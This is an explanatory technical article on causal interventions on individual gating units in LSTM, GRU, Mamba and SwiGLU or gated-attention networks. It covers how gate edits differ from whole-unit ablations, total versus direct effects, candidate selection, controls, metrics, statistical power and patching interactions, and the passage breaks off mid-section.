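# Causal interventions on individual gating units in recurrent and attention-based networks

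## What gating units are and what it means to intervene on one

Each unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever the input. A gate, by contrast, is a multiplier that the network computes afresh from each input, or from its own memory, and it controls how much of another signal passes through.

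Gates are old and very widely used. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces their early success to the LSTM, a 1997 network design, and lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the language models that use a gated neuron called SwiGLU. It is much less clear why gates help. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed SwiGLU, measured an improvement and attributed it to "divine benevolence". Five years later, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, remarked that the literature rarely examines the specific effects of gating.

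One way to study a gate is to force it to a chosen value in a trained network and observe how the network's behaviour changes. Researchers use such experiments to ask whether the gate matters, why an edit might have no effect, and whether a network's thousands of gating units do distinct work or can substitute for one another. Answering these questions requires knowing which number the experimenter changed, and the literature is imprecise about this. Much of the evidence cited about gates comes from silencing a whole unit or attention head, which removes the gate along with everything it acted on.

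### Gates in recurrent networks

Most gates use the sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) = 0.5, σ(4) ≈ 0.98 and σ(−4) ≈ 0.02.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Plain recurrent networks have short memories. Staudemeyer and Rothstein Morris (2019), in *Understanding LSTM*, put the limit at about ten steps, because the signal fed back through the network either shrinks to nothing or blows up, and they credit LSTMs with bridging more than 1,000. An LSTM manages this with cells. Each cell stores one number, c_t, and updates it at step t like this:

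c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · c̃_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

Here c̃_t is a candidate for the new content, which the tanh function squashes into the range from −1 to 1, and h_t is the cell's output, the only part of the cell that the rest of the network receives. The other three symbols are gates. The forget gate f_t multiplies the old content, so despite its name, a value of 1 keeps all of that content and a value of 0 erases it. The input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate enters the cell. The output gate o_t sets how much of the stored number appears in h_t, so a cell with a closed output gate can hold its content for many steps without any of it reaching the rest of the network.

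Every gate has its own weights. The forget gates of a layer, for example, are f_t = σ(U_f h_{t−1} + W_f x_t + b_f), where x_t is the current input, h_{t−1} holds the previous outputs of all the cells in the layer, and U_f, W_f and b_f are learned. The input and output gates have the same form. A gating unit is one component of one of these vectors, such as the forget gate of cell 12. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studies a language model with two layers of 650 cells and three gates per cell, which makes 3,900 gating units.

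Small differences in a forget gate's value compound. A gate held at 0.99 for twenty steps leaves 82% of the original content, while one held at 0.9 leaves 12%.

The GRU is a leaner relative with two gates. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, write it as:

h_t = z_t · h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) · tanh(y_t)

y_t = U_h(r_t · h_{t−1}) + W_h x_t + b_h

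The update gate z_t serves as both the forget gate and the input gate, because the share of old state that a unit keeps and the share of new content that it takes in always add up to one. Clamping z_t at 1 makes the unit keep all of its old state and admit nothing new, and no edit to this gate can separate those two effects. The reset gate r_t acts earlier, scaling a unit's old state before the matrix U_h mixes that state into the candidates. Forcing one unit's reset gate therefore alters the candidates of every unit in the layer, whereas forcing its update gate affects only that unit at that step.

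### Mamba's timestep gate

Mamba is a more recent recurrent design, a "selective state-space model". Its memory gate is called the timestep, Δ, because it represents the interval between samples of a continuously decaying state. After a long interval, little of the old state remains and the new input has a large effect. The network multiplies the old state by exp(Δ_t·A), where A is a learned negative number and Δ_t = softplus(u_t) = log(1 + e^(u_t)). Here u_t is a weighted sum of the current input plus a learned bias.

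That looks unlike an LSTM gate, but *Mamba* (2023) proves that the simplest case is an ordinary one. Take a state of size one and set A = −1. The multiplier on the old state is then exp(−log(1 + e^(u_t))), which equals 1/(1 + e^(u_t)), which is 1 − σ(u_t). Writing g_t for σ(u_t), the whole update becomes:

h_t = (1 − g_t) · h_{t−1} + g_t · x_t

A large Δ resets the state and a small one preserves it, whereas in the GRU above, a high update gate preserves the state. Setting the gate to zero therefore freezes the memory in the network with Δ but discards the carried-over state in the GRU, so a reader who skips the equations can easily interpret a result backwards.

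In Mamba-1, each channel (one of the parallel streams inside a layer) has its own timestep gate, Δ. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, grouped channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels, that share one decay value at each step. The largest Mamba-1 model has 5,120 channels per layer, while the largest Mamba-2 model has 80 heads per layer. Editing one gating unit is therefore much less targeted in Mamba-2, because it affects every channel in the head.

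Both versions also contain another gate, which multiplies the block's result just before output. Papers call this one "the gate" too, but it doesn't affect the memory inside the block, so editing it tests something quite different from editing Δ.

### Gates in transformers

Transformers, the design behind most large language models, have no state of this kind. Each layer reads a list of numbers x for every token (a word or piece of a word) and adds something to it. Part of that addition comes from feed-forward neurons, and in a SwiGLU model one neuron computes:

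silu(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x)

Each w · x is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The result then scales a third set of weights, w_out, and the network adds the scaled weights to the token's running representation. In code, the three weight matrices are usually called gate-proj, up-proj (which holds w_in) and down-proj, as in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024).

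The function silu(u) = u · σ(u) is an unusual gate because it has no upper bound, so a value of 1 does not mean "fully open". It also dips slightly below zero for negative u, to a minimum of about −0.28. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the neuron can add or subtract its output weights, depending on the sign of w_in · x, and that a weakly negative gate reverses which it does. They found neurons where the dip matters. Only the silu distinguishes the gate from the other factor; without it the formula would be symmetric.

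The other part of each layer's addition comes from attention, which lets one position in the text draw on others. Many attention heads run in parallel, and for each position i a head computes o_i = Σ_j A_ij · v_j, a weighted average of vectors v_j taken from the positions it can see. The weights A_ij are computed from the input and multiply a signal, as gates do, but by convention "gate" refers only to multipliers that can be set independently. Attention weights must sum to one across positions, so changing one means changing the others.

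That constraint also leaves an ordinary head with no simple way to contribute nothing. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, describe a workaround in image models, where some heads put nearly all of their weight on one position whose vector is close to zero. A gate makes this unnecessary. Qiu and colleagues multiply the head's output by a sigmoid of the current token's representation:

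o′_i = o_i · σ(w · x_i)

One trained version of the model has a single gate value per head, and another has a separate value for each dimension of the head's output. With 32 heads of 128 dimensions, a layer has 32 gating units in the first version and 4,096 in the second.

These gates are different from the multipliers that some researchers also call gates. To find out which heads a transformer can do without, researchers often add a multiplier to each head, leaving it at 1 for normal operation and setting it to 0 to remove the head. This multiplier does not respond to the input and has no counterpart in the original network, so setting it to 0 provides no information about gating.

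### Forcing a value and rerunning the rest

Intervening on a number inside a network means setting it to a chosen value and recomputing everything downstream as usual, with the weights unchanged. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the notation of causal inference for this, do(Z = z′). The intervention replaces the function that normally computes Z with the constant z′, so Z no longer depends on anything that came before it.

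*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives the example of a tiny network that receives the inputs 0 and 1. Its two hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94, and its output is −1.2, which counts as "false" because it is below zero. Setting the first hidden unit to 1.34 while keeping the inputs the same raises the output to 0.48, which counts as "true".

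An intervention can force the gate to the same constant for every input, which is called clamping, or to the value that gate took when the network ran on a different input, which is called patching.

Reading activations is different from intervening on them, though the two often appear in the same paper. Lakretz and colleagues intervened on whole LSTM units by fixing each unit's output at zero, one unit at a time, and found two units whose loss badly damaged the network's ability to match a verb to a distant subject. They then read the gates of those two units by plotting their activations, and saw roughly what storage would require, with the forget gate staying high between the subject and the verb. This is a good account of how the units work, and the equations support it, but Lakretz and colleagues did not test it by forcing a gate.

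In a recurrent network, even a single edit spreads quickly. Clamping one cell's forget gate at step 5 changes the cell's content and therefore its output h_5, which feeds every gate of every cell in that layer at step 6. If the clamp stays on for the whole sentence, the old cell content that the gate scales is soon itself a result of the clamping.

### Gate edits and whole-unit ablations

A gate edit changes the gate's value but leaves the incoming gated signal as the network computed it. A whole-unit ablation silences the unit's output, which removes the effect of both the gate and the signal. "Ablation" on its own usually means whole-unit ablation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as removing or disabling a component, usually by setting its value to zero or to its average over a training distribution.

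| Network | One gating unit | The signal it multiplies | Gate edit | Whole-unit ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Forget gate f of one cell | The cell's old content | Force f | Force the cell's output h to 0 |
| GRU | Update gate z of one unit | Old state and, through 1 − z, the new candidate | Force z | Force the unit's state h to 0 |
| Mamba-1 | Timestep Δ of one channel | Old state and new input | Force Δ | Force the channel's output to 0 |
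| Mamba-2 | Timestep Δ of one head | The same, for all the head's channels | Force Δ | Force the head's output to 0 |
| SwiGLU transformer | silu(w_gate · x) of one neuron | w_in · x | Force the silu value | Force the product to 0 |
| Gated attention | σ(w · x) of one head | The head's output | Force the sigmoid value | Force the gated output to 0 |

Editing a gate and ablating the whole unit can have very different effects. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) tested both on the heads in Mamba-2 models whose Δ rises most at the start of a text. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, removing the part of Δ that responds to the input raised the loss on predicting line breaks by 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output raised it by 7.32. Each additional nat of loss divides the probability of the right token by about 2.7, so the gate edit reduced that probability by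 roughly 15%, and the whole-unit ablation divided it by about 1,500.

Someone who ran only the second experiment might have concluded that the timestep gate is vital at line breaks. In the first experiment, a learned bias still gave each head a fixed timestep, so the result shows only that these heads hardly need Δ to vary with the input for this prediction. They may still need Δ to have a sensible value.

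An intervention's name is not a reliable guide to its effect. One of Jiang and Zhang's interventions, "gate_zero", silences the head's output by multiplying it by zero.

### Total and direct effects

A gate can influence the output by more than one route. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes the simplest case, with three nodes: A feeds B, and A also feeds C, which feeds B. The total effect of A on B is the change in B after forcing A and letting everything else respond. The direct effect is the change through the A-to-B connection alone, with C held at its original value. The indirect effect is the change through C.

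Suppose a gate multiplies a signal of 2 to produce A, C is −A/2, and B is A + C. With the gate at 1, A is 2, C is −1 and B is 1. If we close the gate and rerun everything, A, C and B all become 0, so the total effect on B is −1. If we close the gate but hold C at −1, B becomes −1, so the direct effect is −2. The direct effect is twice the total effect because, when C is free to change, its rise from −1 to 0 offsets half of the fall in A.

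An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. In the 7-billion-parameter language model that McGrath and colleagues studied, the total effect of removing a layer was often smaller than its direct effect, partly because later layers compensated for the loss, which is known as self-repair. Measuring a direct effect requires holding the other routes fixed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes one method, path patching, as isolating one component's effect on a single other component. An LSTM's forget gate has no direct connection to the network's output. It influences the output through the cell's content, the output gate and all the later steps, so editing the forget gate measures their combined effect.

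### Necessity and sufficiency

Saying that a gate matters for a behaviour can mean that it is necessary or that it is sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

Suppose a network has to choose between "is" and "are". Two gates each pass a signal of 1 when the subject is plural, and the network picks "are" whenever the sum of the signals is above 0.5. On a plural sentence, the sum is 2. Closing either gate alone lowers it to 1, so the network still picks "are". Each gate is therefore sufficient for that answer, but neither is necessary. An experimenter who closes them one at a time gets two null results and may conclude that neither gate has any effect, although closing both flips the answer. If the threshold were 1.5 instead, with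 the same gates and signals, each gate would be necessary and neither would be sufficient.

An experimenter tests whether a component is necessary by removing it. To test whether it is sufficient, *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends patching, which means running the network on an input that lacks the relevant information, inserting the component's value from a run that had it, and checking whether the behaviour appears. A harsher version, which *Retrieval and competition* (2026) applied to a model of proteins, sets every component to zero except those being tested.

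Researchers often run one of these tests and report the other property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the common case where a patch changes the output and the write-up presents the patched components as the mechanism. The patch shows that intervening on those components is one way to change the output. Other components might change it equally well, and the patched ones might not be necessary. A patch can even work through a pathway that the network was not using. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes an edit that worked by activating a dormant part of the model. That survey recommends treating necessity and sufficiency as relative to the edits and inputs that researchers have tested.

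Sufficiency tests suit gates poorly because a gate can only pass on the signal that reaches it. Patching the gate value from a plural sentence into a run on a singular one leaves that signal unchanged, so the model may never produce "are", even if the gate governs the choice of verb on every plural sentence. Patching the signal as well would probably produce "are", but the experiment would then no longer be an edit to the gate alone.

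## Choosing the units, the controls and the measure

Even the small LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied has 3,900 gating units, and anyone who edits enough of them will find one that seems to matter. Whether the finding means anything depends largely on how the units, the comparisons and the measure of damage were chosen before the first edit.

### Picking candidates

The most thorough method is to ablate every unit in turn, as Lakretz and colleagues did with their network's 1,300 units when they tested its subject–verb agreement. This requires no theory about which units matter, but it misses any unit whose function another unit can take over. Their network showed signs of such backup. Silencing single units did not hurt performance on easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", and when Lakretz and colleagues left out the two most important units, a simple classifier could still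 tell from the activity of the others whether the subject was plural. Testing units in combination could reveal backup, but it soon becomes impossible because 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs and about 118 billion sets of four.

A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Researchers often rank units by how much they help the probe. The ranking shows which units carry information about the property, but the network may never use the information in those units. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared several rankings in multilingual BERT, a transformer that represents each word with 768 numbers per layer, none of which is a gate. The units ranked highest by the probe that was generally most accurate mattered less to the model's predictions than those ranked highest by difference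 in average activation. Whichever ranking they followed, they could usually set about 400 of the 768 numbers in layer 2 to zero without changing the output.

Ranking units by activation strength needs no probe. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and picked the values in the layers' outputs that responded more strongly to the sentences than to the non-words. The equivalent for gates is to pick those that open widest on certain tokens, which is roughly how Jiang and Zhang chose their Mamba heads. The selection depends heavily on the exact rule. Jiang and Zhang predicted that at least three of four related measures would pick sets of units whose overlap with theirs was above 0.4 (the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either). The actual overlap was between 0.07 and 0.15,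 and chance would give about 0.05. Ranking by size also puts closed gates last, although an input gate that stays at zero may protect a memory from being overwritten.

Gradients are cheap, because a single backward pass through the network shows how fast the loss would change if each gate moved slightly. For sigmoid gates they have a particular blind spot, which follows from equations in Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), *The RNN Homunculus*. If u is the gate's input before the sigmoid, g its value and L the loss, then:

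∂L/∂u = ∂L/∂g · g(1 − g)

The factor g(1 − g) is 0.25 for a half-open gate and 0.0099 for a gate at 0.99, about 25 times smaller. A forget gate at 0.99 may be preserving a memory across a whole sentence, and forcing it to 0.5 for twenty steps would leave about a millionth of the content. Ranking gates by the gradient with respect to their pre-activations, which includes this factor, would still put that gate near the bottom. Using ∂L/∂g instead removes the factor, but it still estimates only the effect of small changes, and clamping usually makes a large one.

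Researchers can read connection weights without running the network. Units in the LSTM's second layer feed the output directly, so their weights show whether they push towards singular or plural verbs. Lakretz and colleagues found ten more units whose output weights clearly separated singular from plural verbs, none of which had stood out when silenced alone. Gerstner and Schütze similarly sort gated transformer neurons by their weights. Weights show what a unit would do if it were active, but not when or how strongly it is active. They show even less about an LSTM's forget gate, which has no direct connection to the output.

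All these methods score units separately. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, searched for groups instead. Using the same LSTM, they replaced its outputs h with:

ĥ = (1 − m) · h + m · b

For each unit, m is either 0, which leaves the unit alone, or 1, which replaces its output with the value in b. Training adjusts m and b to lower the ratio p(d)/p(t), where d is the verb form the network originally preferred and t is the other form. The network's own weights stay fixed. Once the ratio falls below 1, the edit has made the network prefer t. A limit on the number of 1s keeps the group of edited units small, and a penalty discourages changes to the network's other predictions.

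Gradient-based training can't adjust a switch that is strictly on or off. De Cao and colleagues therefore made the mask "differentiable" by letting each entry of m vary randomly between 0 and 1 during training, using a distribution with a real chance of landing on exactly 0. They rounded the entries afterwards.

The method flipped the verb in 91.5% of cases by editing an average of 5.7 units, only at the subject of the sentence. The search took half an hour. Integrated gradients, a gradient-based ranking, flipped the verb in 31.5% of cases with 26 units, but the comparison is uneven because De Cao and colleagues set the units in that ranking to zero, while they learned the best replacement values for the units their own method chose.

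A successful mask shows that forcing certain units to certain values can flip the verb. The network may not normally rely on those units, and other groups might work equally well. Lakretz and colleagues had found units 776 and 988 by ablation, but unit 776 appeared in only two of ten runs and unit 988 in only one. For edits applied at every step, the preprint, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), listed six units, and the published paper listed two. The masks also replaced whole outputs, so they provide no direct evidence about gates. An experimenter could apply the same method to forget gates by keeping b between 0 and 1.

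### Why gate readings mislead

It is tempting to skip all this and look at the gates themselves, taking a high forget gate as evidence of memory.

In a study released in October 2026, Fan and colleagues trained small LSTMs to tell whether two tokens at opposite ends of a 100-token sequence matched, with random filler in between. A network trained only on such sequences stayed near chance. When 40% of the training sequences had both tokens near the end, the network learned the full-length task too, and its average forget gate on filler tokens rose during training. Fan and colleagues warn that this average alone doesn't determine whether the network preserved its state, because the cell's content also depends on the input gate and the candidate, and its output also depends on the output gate.

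Suppose a cell holds the value 1, its forget gate is at 0.95, its input gate is at 0.9 and the candidate is −1. The new content is 0.95 − 0.9 = 0.05, so the memory is almost gone even though the forget gate is nearly fully open.

Averaging gate values can also hide how much individual cells retain. Fan and colleagues averaged over all the cells in the network and all the filler tokens in a batch. If ten cells all have forget gates at 0.9, each keeps about 0.003% of its content across 98 filler tokens. If nine gates are at 1 and one is at 0, the average is still 0.9, but nine cells keep all their content.

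Fan and colleagues also checked how much the LSTM's output h changed at each step, and found smaller changes on filler tokens than on the two tokens that mattered. This is better evidence, but h has already passed through the output gate, so it can stay steady while the stored content changes. The plots also show single training runs. Fan and colleagues suggest intervening on the learned gates to find out which behaviours account for the network's success.

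### Screening many units at once

If none of the 1,300 units matters, testing each one at the 5% significance level would still produce about 65 false positives. Testing all 3,900 gating units would produce about 195.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the mistake with an untrained BERT model whose weights were random. Some of the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes this error. A stricter check is to run the entire selection procedure on a randomised copy of the network and see how well its best units score.

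The standard remedy for false positives is to retest the candidates on data that were not used to choose them. Of 65 chance findings, about three would pass a second test at the 5% level. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00004 here, removes nearly all chance findings at the first stage but also discards weaker real effects.

Retesting also corrects the estimated size of an effect, because the units that score highest in a screen usually do so partly by chance. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) reports an example from video question answering, in which a method for choosing which video frame to show a model appeared to raise accuracy by 10 points on 200 questions (p = 0.009). On the full set of 900, the gain was 2.7 points and no longer significant. For another comparison in the same paper, the effect was in the wrong direction in 36%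 of random 200-question subsets.

Held-out sentences are not fully independent if they reuse the same words. Lakretz and colleagues generated their sentences from pools of 20 nouns, 15 verbs and a few dozen other words, and De Cao and colleagues took both their training and evaluation sentences from that kind of data. A unit that responds oddly to one noun could pass both tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates the effect of related test items on real benchmarks. In a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. It is safer to hold out some words as well as some sentences.

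An experimenter can also limit the problem by naming the important tests in advance. Jiang and Zhang ran 6,048 combinations of model, edit, layers and task, enough to produce about 300 chance findings at the 5% level. They did not correct for this across the whole grid, but based their main claims on combinations they had registered beforehand. This protects only those claims, and three other findings failed to replicate on a second body of text.

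### Controls

Editing a trained network usually worsens its performance, so experimenters need to compare the drop with the effect of a similar edit elsewhere. In the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, Jiang and Zhang fixed the multiplier on the output of their selected heads at 1, and the loss on one set of texts rose by 2.40 nats. Doing the same to random sets of equal size raised it by 1.80 nats on average, so only 0.60 nats of the increase can be attributed to the choice of heads.

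The size of the control set is the easiest property to match, and the only one that AlKhamissi and colleagues matched. They zeroed the 1% of values that responded most selectively to sentences, and the models began to produce gibberish. Zeroing an equal number of random values did little harm. But zeroing a large value is a bigger change than zeroing a small one, so part of the difference may come from how active the selected units were. In one Mamba-1 model, for example, Jiang and Zhang found that a control set matched for gate activation did as much damage as the selected one. Depth matters too, because a change in an early layer passes through every later layer.

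A reasonable control for a single gate is a group of other gates of the same type in the same layer, each edited alone. The edit should move each control gate as far as it moves the gate being studied. Clamping a forget gate at 1 barely changes it if it normally sits at 0.99, but substantially changes the cell's behavior if the gate normally sits at 0.3. Comparing the effects of these two edits would mostly measure the difference in their size.

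One random control set isn't enough, since it may be unusually harmful or harmless. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the smallest possible p-value in a randomised comparison with B random draws is 1/(B + 1). Twenty control sets are therefore just enough to reach the 5% level, while the three used by AlKhamissi and colleagues could not give a p-value below 25% in any one model. Jiang and Zhang used 30 for their main Mamba-2 results. Their confidence intervals reflect the variation among those 30 sets, but not the uncertainty from the choice of documents or the selection of the heads themselves.

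The experimenter also needs an off-target task, which the edit should leave intact, because an edit that damages the model as a whole will also impair subject–verb agreement. Lakretz and colleagues could use their easy sentences for this. The network still performed well on them without either of its two most important units, which suggests that those units do something specific to harder sentences. However, accuracy on the easy sentences was close to 100%, and a network's confidence can fall considerably before it starts getting such sentences wrong, so off-target damage is easier to see in the loss.

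### Accuracy, logit difference and loss

For a choice between two words, accuracy is the share of sentences in which the network gives the right word a higher probability than the wrong one. The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right word's probability to the wrong word's. The loss, in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the right word's probability.

Suppose the right word is "are". The table shows the same sentence before any edit and after two different edits.

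| | p("are") | p("is") | Correct? | Logit difference | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.60 | 0.01 | Yes | 4.09 | 0.51 |
| Edit A | 0.30 | 0.10 | Yes | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Edit B | 0.30 | 0.005 | Yes | 4.09 | 1.20 |

Accuracy detects neither edit, and the loss detects both but doesn't distinguish between them. The logit difference shows that edit A has weakened the network's distinction between singular and plural, while edit B has lowered the probability it assigns to a verb such as "is" or "are" coming next. Edit A is the result of interest for a gate that supposedly carries grammatical number.

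The logit difference depends only on the two words being compared, so an edit could push both their probabilities down to a millionth without changing it. Loss on ordinary text is therefore a useful second measure.

The measured loss also depends on which tokens the experimenter scores. Jiang and Zhang found the increase of 7.32 nats after silencing certain heads because they scored line breaks separately. If one token in fifty were a line break and the loss on all other tokens stayed the same, the average increase over the whole text would be about 0.15 nats.

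All three measures can be calculated from the network's probabilities, without sampling and grading an answer. Miller estimates that using the probabilities instead of sampled answers removes two thirds of the variance if the questions are spread evenly from very hard to very easy.

### What 600 sentences can show

Lakretz and colleagues used 600 sentences in each condition, and on many of the conditions the intact network scored about 99%. Suppose an experimenter tests the original network on one set of 600 such sentences and the edited network on another. The standard error of the difference between the two accuracies is:

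√(2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 600) ≈ 0.0057

The standard error is 0.57 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.1 points, each way, and this design can't resolve a change much smaller than that. Accuracy becomes more variable as it falls below 99%, so the smallest drop that would count as significant is larger, about 1.5 points, or nine sentences. The true drop would have to be about 2.3 points for the design to have an 80% chance of detecting it, a level that *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as a common minimum.

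Running both networks on the same sentences makes it possible to detect smaller drops. McNemar's test, the usual choice for such paired results, counts only the sentences on which the two networks disagree. If the edit made no real difference, it would be equally likely to break or fix each of these sentences. If it breaks six and fixes none, the chance of a split that uneven in either direction is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, so a drop of one point is now significant. If it breaks eight and fixes two, the drop is still one point, but the p-value rises to 0.11.

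Pairing helps more when the two sets of scores are more strongly correlated. If their correlation is ρ and their variances are equal, pairing reduces the variance of the comparison to 1 − ρ times its unpaired value. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. A network with one edited gate resembles the original far more closely than two separate models resemble each other. At a correlation of 0.95, an unpaired test would need 20 times as many questions.

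Pairing helps most with a continuous measure. Suppose an edit lowers the logit difference by 0.1 on average. Suppose also that the logit difference varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 2, and the change caused by the edit varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. With separate sets of 600 sentences, the standard error is about 0.12, which is larger than the effect. With the same 600 sentences, it is 0.02, so the effect is nearly five standard errors and can be detected even if the edit doesn't change the predicted verb in any sentence.

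These numbers also limit what an experimenter can conclude from finding no effect. An edit that changes the answer on none of 600 sentences could still change it on up to about 0.5% of all such sentences. Lakretz and colleagues left drops of less than 10% out of their table, so their screen can't rule out effects much larger than 0.5%. Before calling a result null, an experimenter has to decide how small an effect must be to no longer matter. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, 900 questions were enough to rule out differences of five points between methods of choosing video frames, but not differences of three.

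### Before the run

An experimenter should write down the following before making any edits:

- The exact value to edit, including the gate, the unit, the layer and the time steps, and the behaviour that should change.
- The rule for choosing candidates, how many units it will screen, and which sentences and words to keep back for the retest.
- One main measure and the tokens on which to calculate it.
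- The smallest change worth detecting, and enough paired sentences to detect it.
- At least 20 control edits, matched for number of units, depth and how far each edit moves the gate.
- An off-target task, and how much damage to it is acceptable.
- The range of results that will count as no effect.

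## Choosing where to edit and what value to put in

To edit a gate, an experimenter chooses the intervention surface, which is the point in the computation where the new value goes in, and then the value. A single LSTM forget gate has several surfaces: the weighted sum that feeds the sigmoid, the gate's value after the sigmoid, the product of that value and the old cell content, the updated cell, and the cell's output. Edits at these points test different things, even if two papers describe them as "zeroing the gate".

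### Why zeroing can't separate a gate from its signal

Later layers receive a gate g and its signal u only as the product g · u. Setting either one to zero makes the product zero, so the network's behaviour can't show which of the two mattered. Jiang and Zhang made both edits, labelled "gate_zero" and "u_zero", in their Mamba models and got identical results in every condition.

Closing some gates is equivalent to ablating the whole unit. Setting the silu value of a SwiGLU neuron to zero removes the neuron. Closing an LSTM cell's output gate, as Lakretz and colleagues did, sets its output h to zero. Setting a forget gate to zero, however, erases the cell's old content but still lets new content in through the input gate.

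The remedy is to run the network on a second input and patch the gate and the signal separately. Suppose the gate is 2 and the signal is 3 on the first input, while the gate is 0.5 and the signal is 1 on the second.

| | Gate | Signal | Product | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input, no edit | 2 | 3 | 6 | |
| Gate patched | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| Signal patched | 2 | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| Both patched | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −5.5 |

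Both factors matter here, and the gate matters slightly more. But the two separate changes add up to −8.5, while patching both changes the product by only −5.5. Writing g′ and u′ for the values on the second input, and multiplying out, gives:

g′u′ − gu = (g′ − g)u + g(u′ − u) + (g′ − g)(u′ − u)

The gate patch contributes (g′ − g)u = −4.5 and the signal patch contributes g(u′ − u) = −4. The remainder, (g′ − g)(u′ − u) = (−1.5) × (−2) = 3, is the interaction term. It is positive because the two losses overlap. Once the gate has dropped to 0.5, the signal's fall from 3 to 1 lowers the product by 1 instead of 4.

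The interaction also makes the result depend on the direction of the patch. Inserting the second input's gate into the first run lowers the product by 4.5, while inserting the first input's gate into the second run raises it by only 1.5, from 0.5 to 2. The difference between 4.5 and 1.5 is again the interaction term. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the same holds for any component of a transformer. The interaction is larger when the two inputs' activations differ more and when the downstream computation is more strongly curved. A product is about the simplest function with this kind of curvature.

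Their experiments patched whole attention heads, and the two directions of patching could give very different results. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives something to someone. The correct answer is "John". The second input uses three different names, so no name repeats. Restoring one head's original output in the run on the second input raised the logit difference by 2.58, while inserting the head's output from the second input into the original run lowered it by 0.29. Across all heads in GPT-2 medium, the rankings from the two directions had a correlation of 0.15 on this task. When the two inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996. So it helps to choose a second input that is close to the first, and to patch in both directions.

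An experimenter should also patch both factors together, as a reference for the separate patches. If the signal in the example above were 10 on the second input instead of 1, patching both would give 5, a change of −1, but patching the gate alone would still change the product by −4.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, part of a transformer's internal state has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction. A large effect from a gate patch is therefore poor evidence that the gate alone carries the information.

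A different method avoids the interaction term altogether. Freeze one factor at its average over the two inputs, and let the other vary. With ḡ = (g + g′)/2 and ū = (u + u′)/2:

g′u′ − gu = ū(g′ − g) + ḡ(u′ − u)

In the example, ū is 2 and ḡ is 1.25, so the gate accounts for −3 and the signal for −2.5, which add up to exactly −5.5. The interaction is split equally between the two factors. The split is exact only at the neuron, because later layers can add further interactions.

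*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applied this freeze to seven language models of roughly one to three billion parameters. A simple classifier can separate true sentences from false ones using these models' internal state, but less well after a certain layer. To find out whether gates or signals cause the decline, the experiment froze each in turn over the next three layers, at the last token of matched true and false sentences. Freezing the signals raised the classifier's score by 0.064 to 0.123, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while freezing the gates raised it by 0.008 to 0.113. In six of the seven models, freezing the signals had at least twice the effect of freezing the gates. In the seventh, TinyLlama, freezing the gates had a slightly larger effect. With 250 pairs of sentences, a single score has a standard error of about 0.022, so some of the smaller gate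 effects could be noise. The freeze also covered every gate in the layer, so it doesn't measure the effect of any single gating unit.

### Before or after the nonlinearity

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* froze the gate's value after the activation function. Freezing the weighted sum that goes into the function instead reversed the sign of the result.

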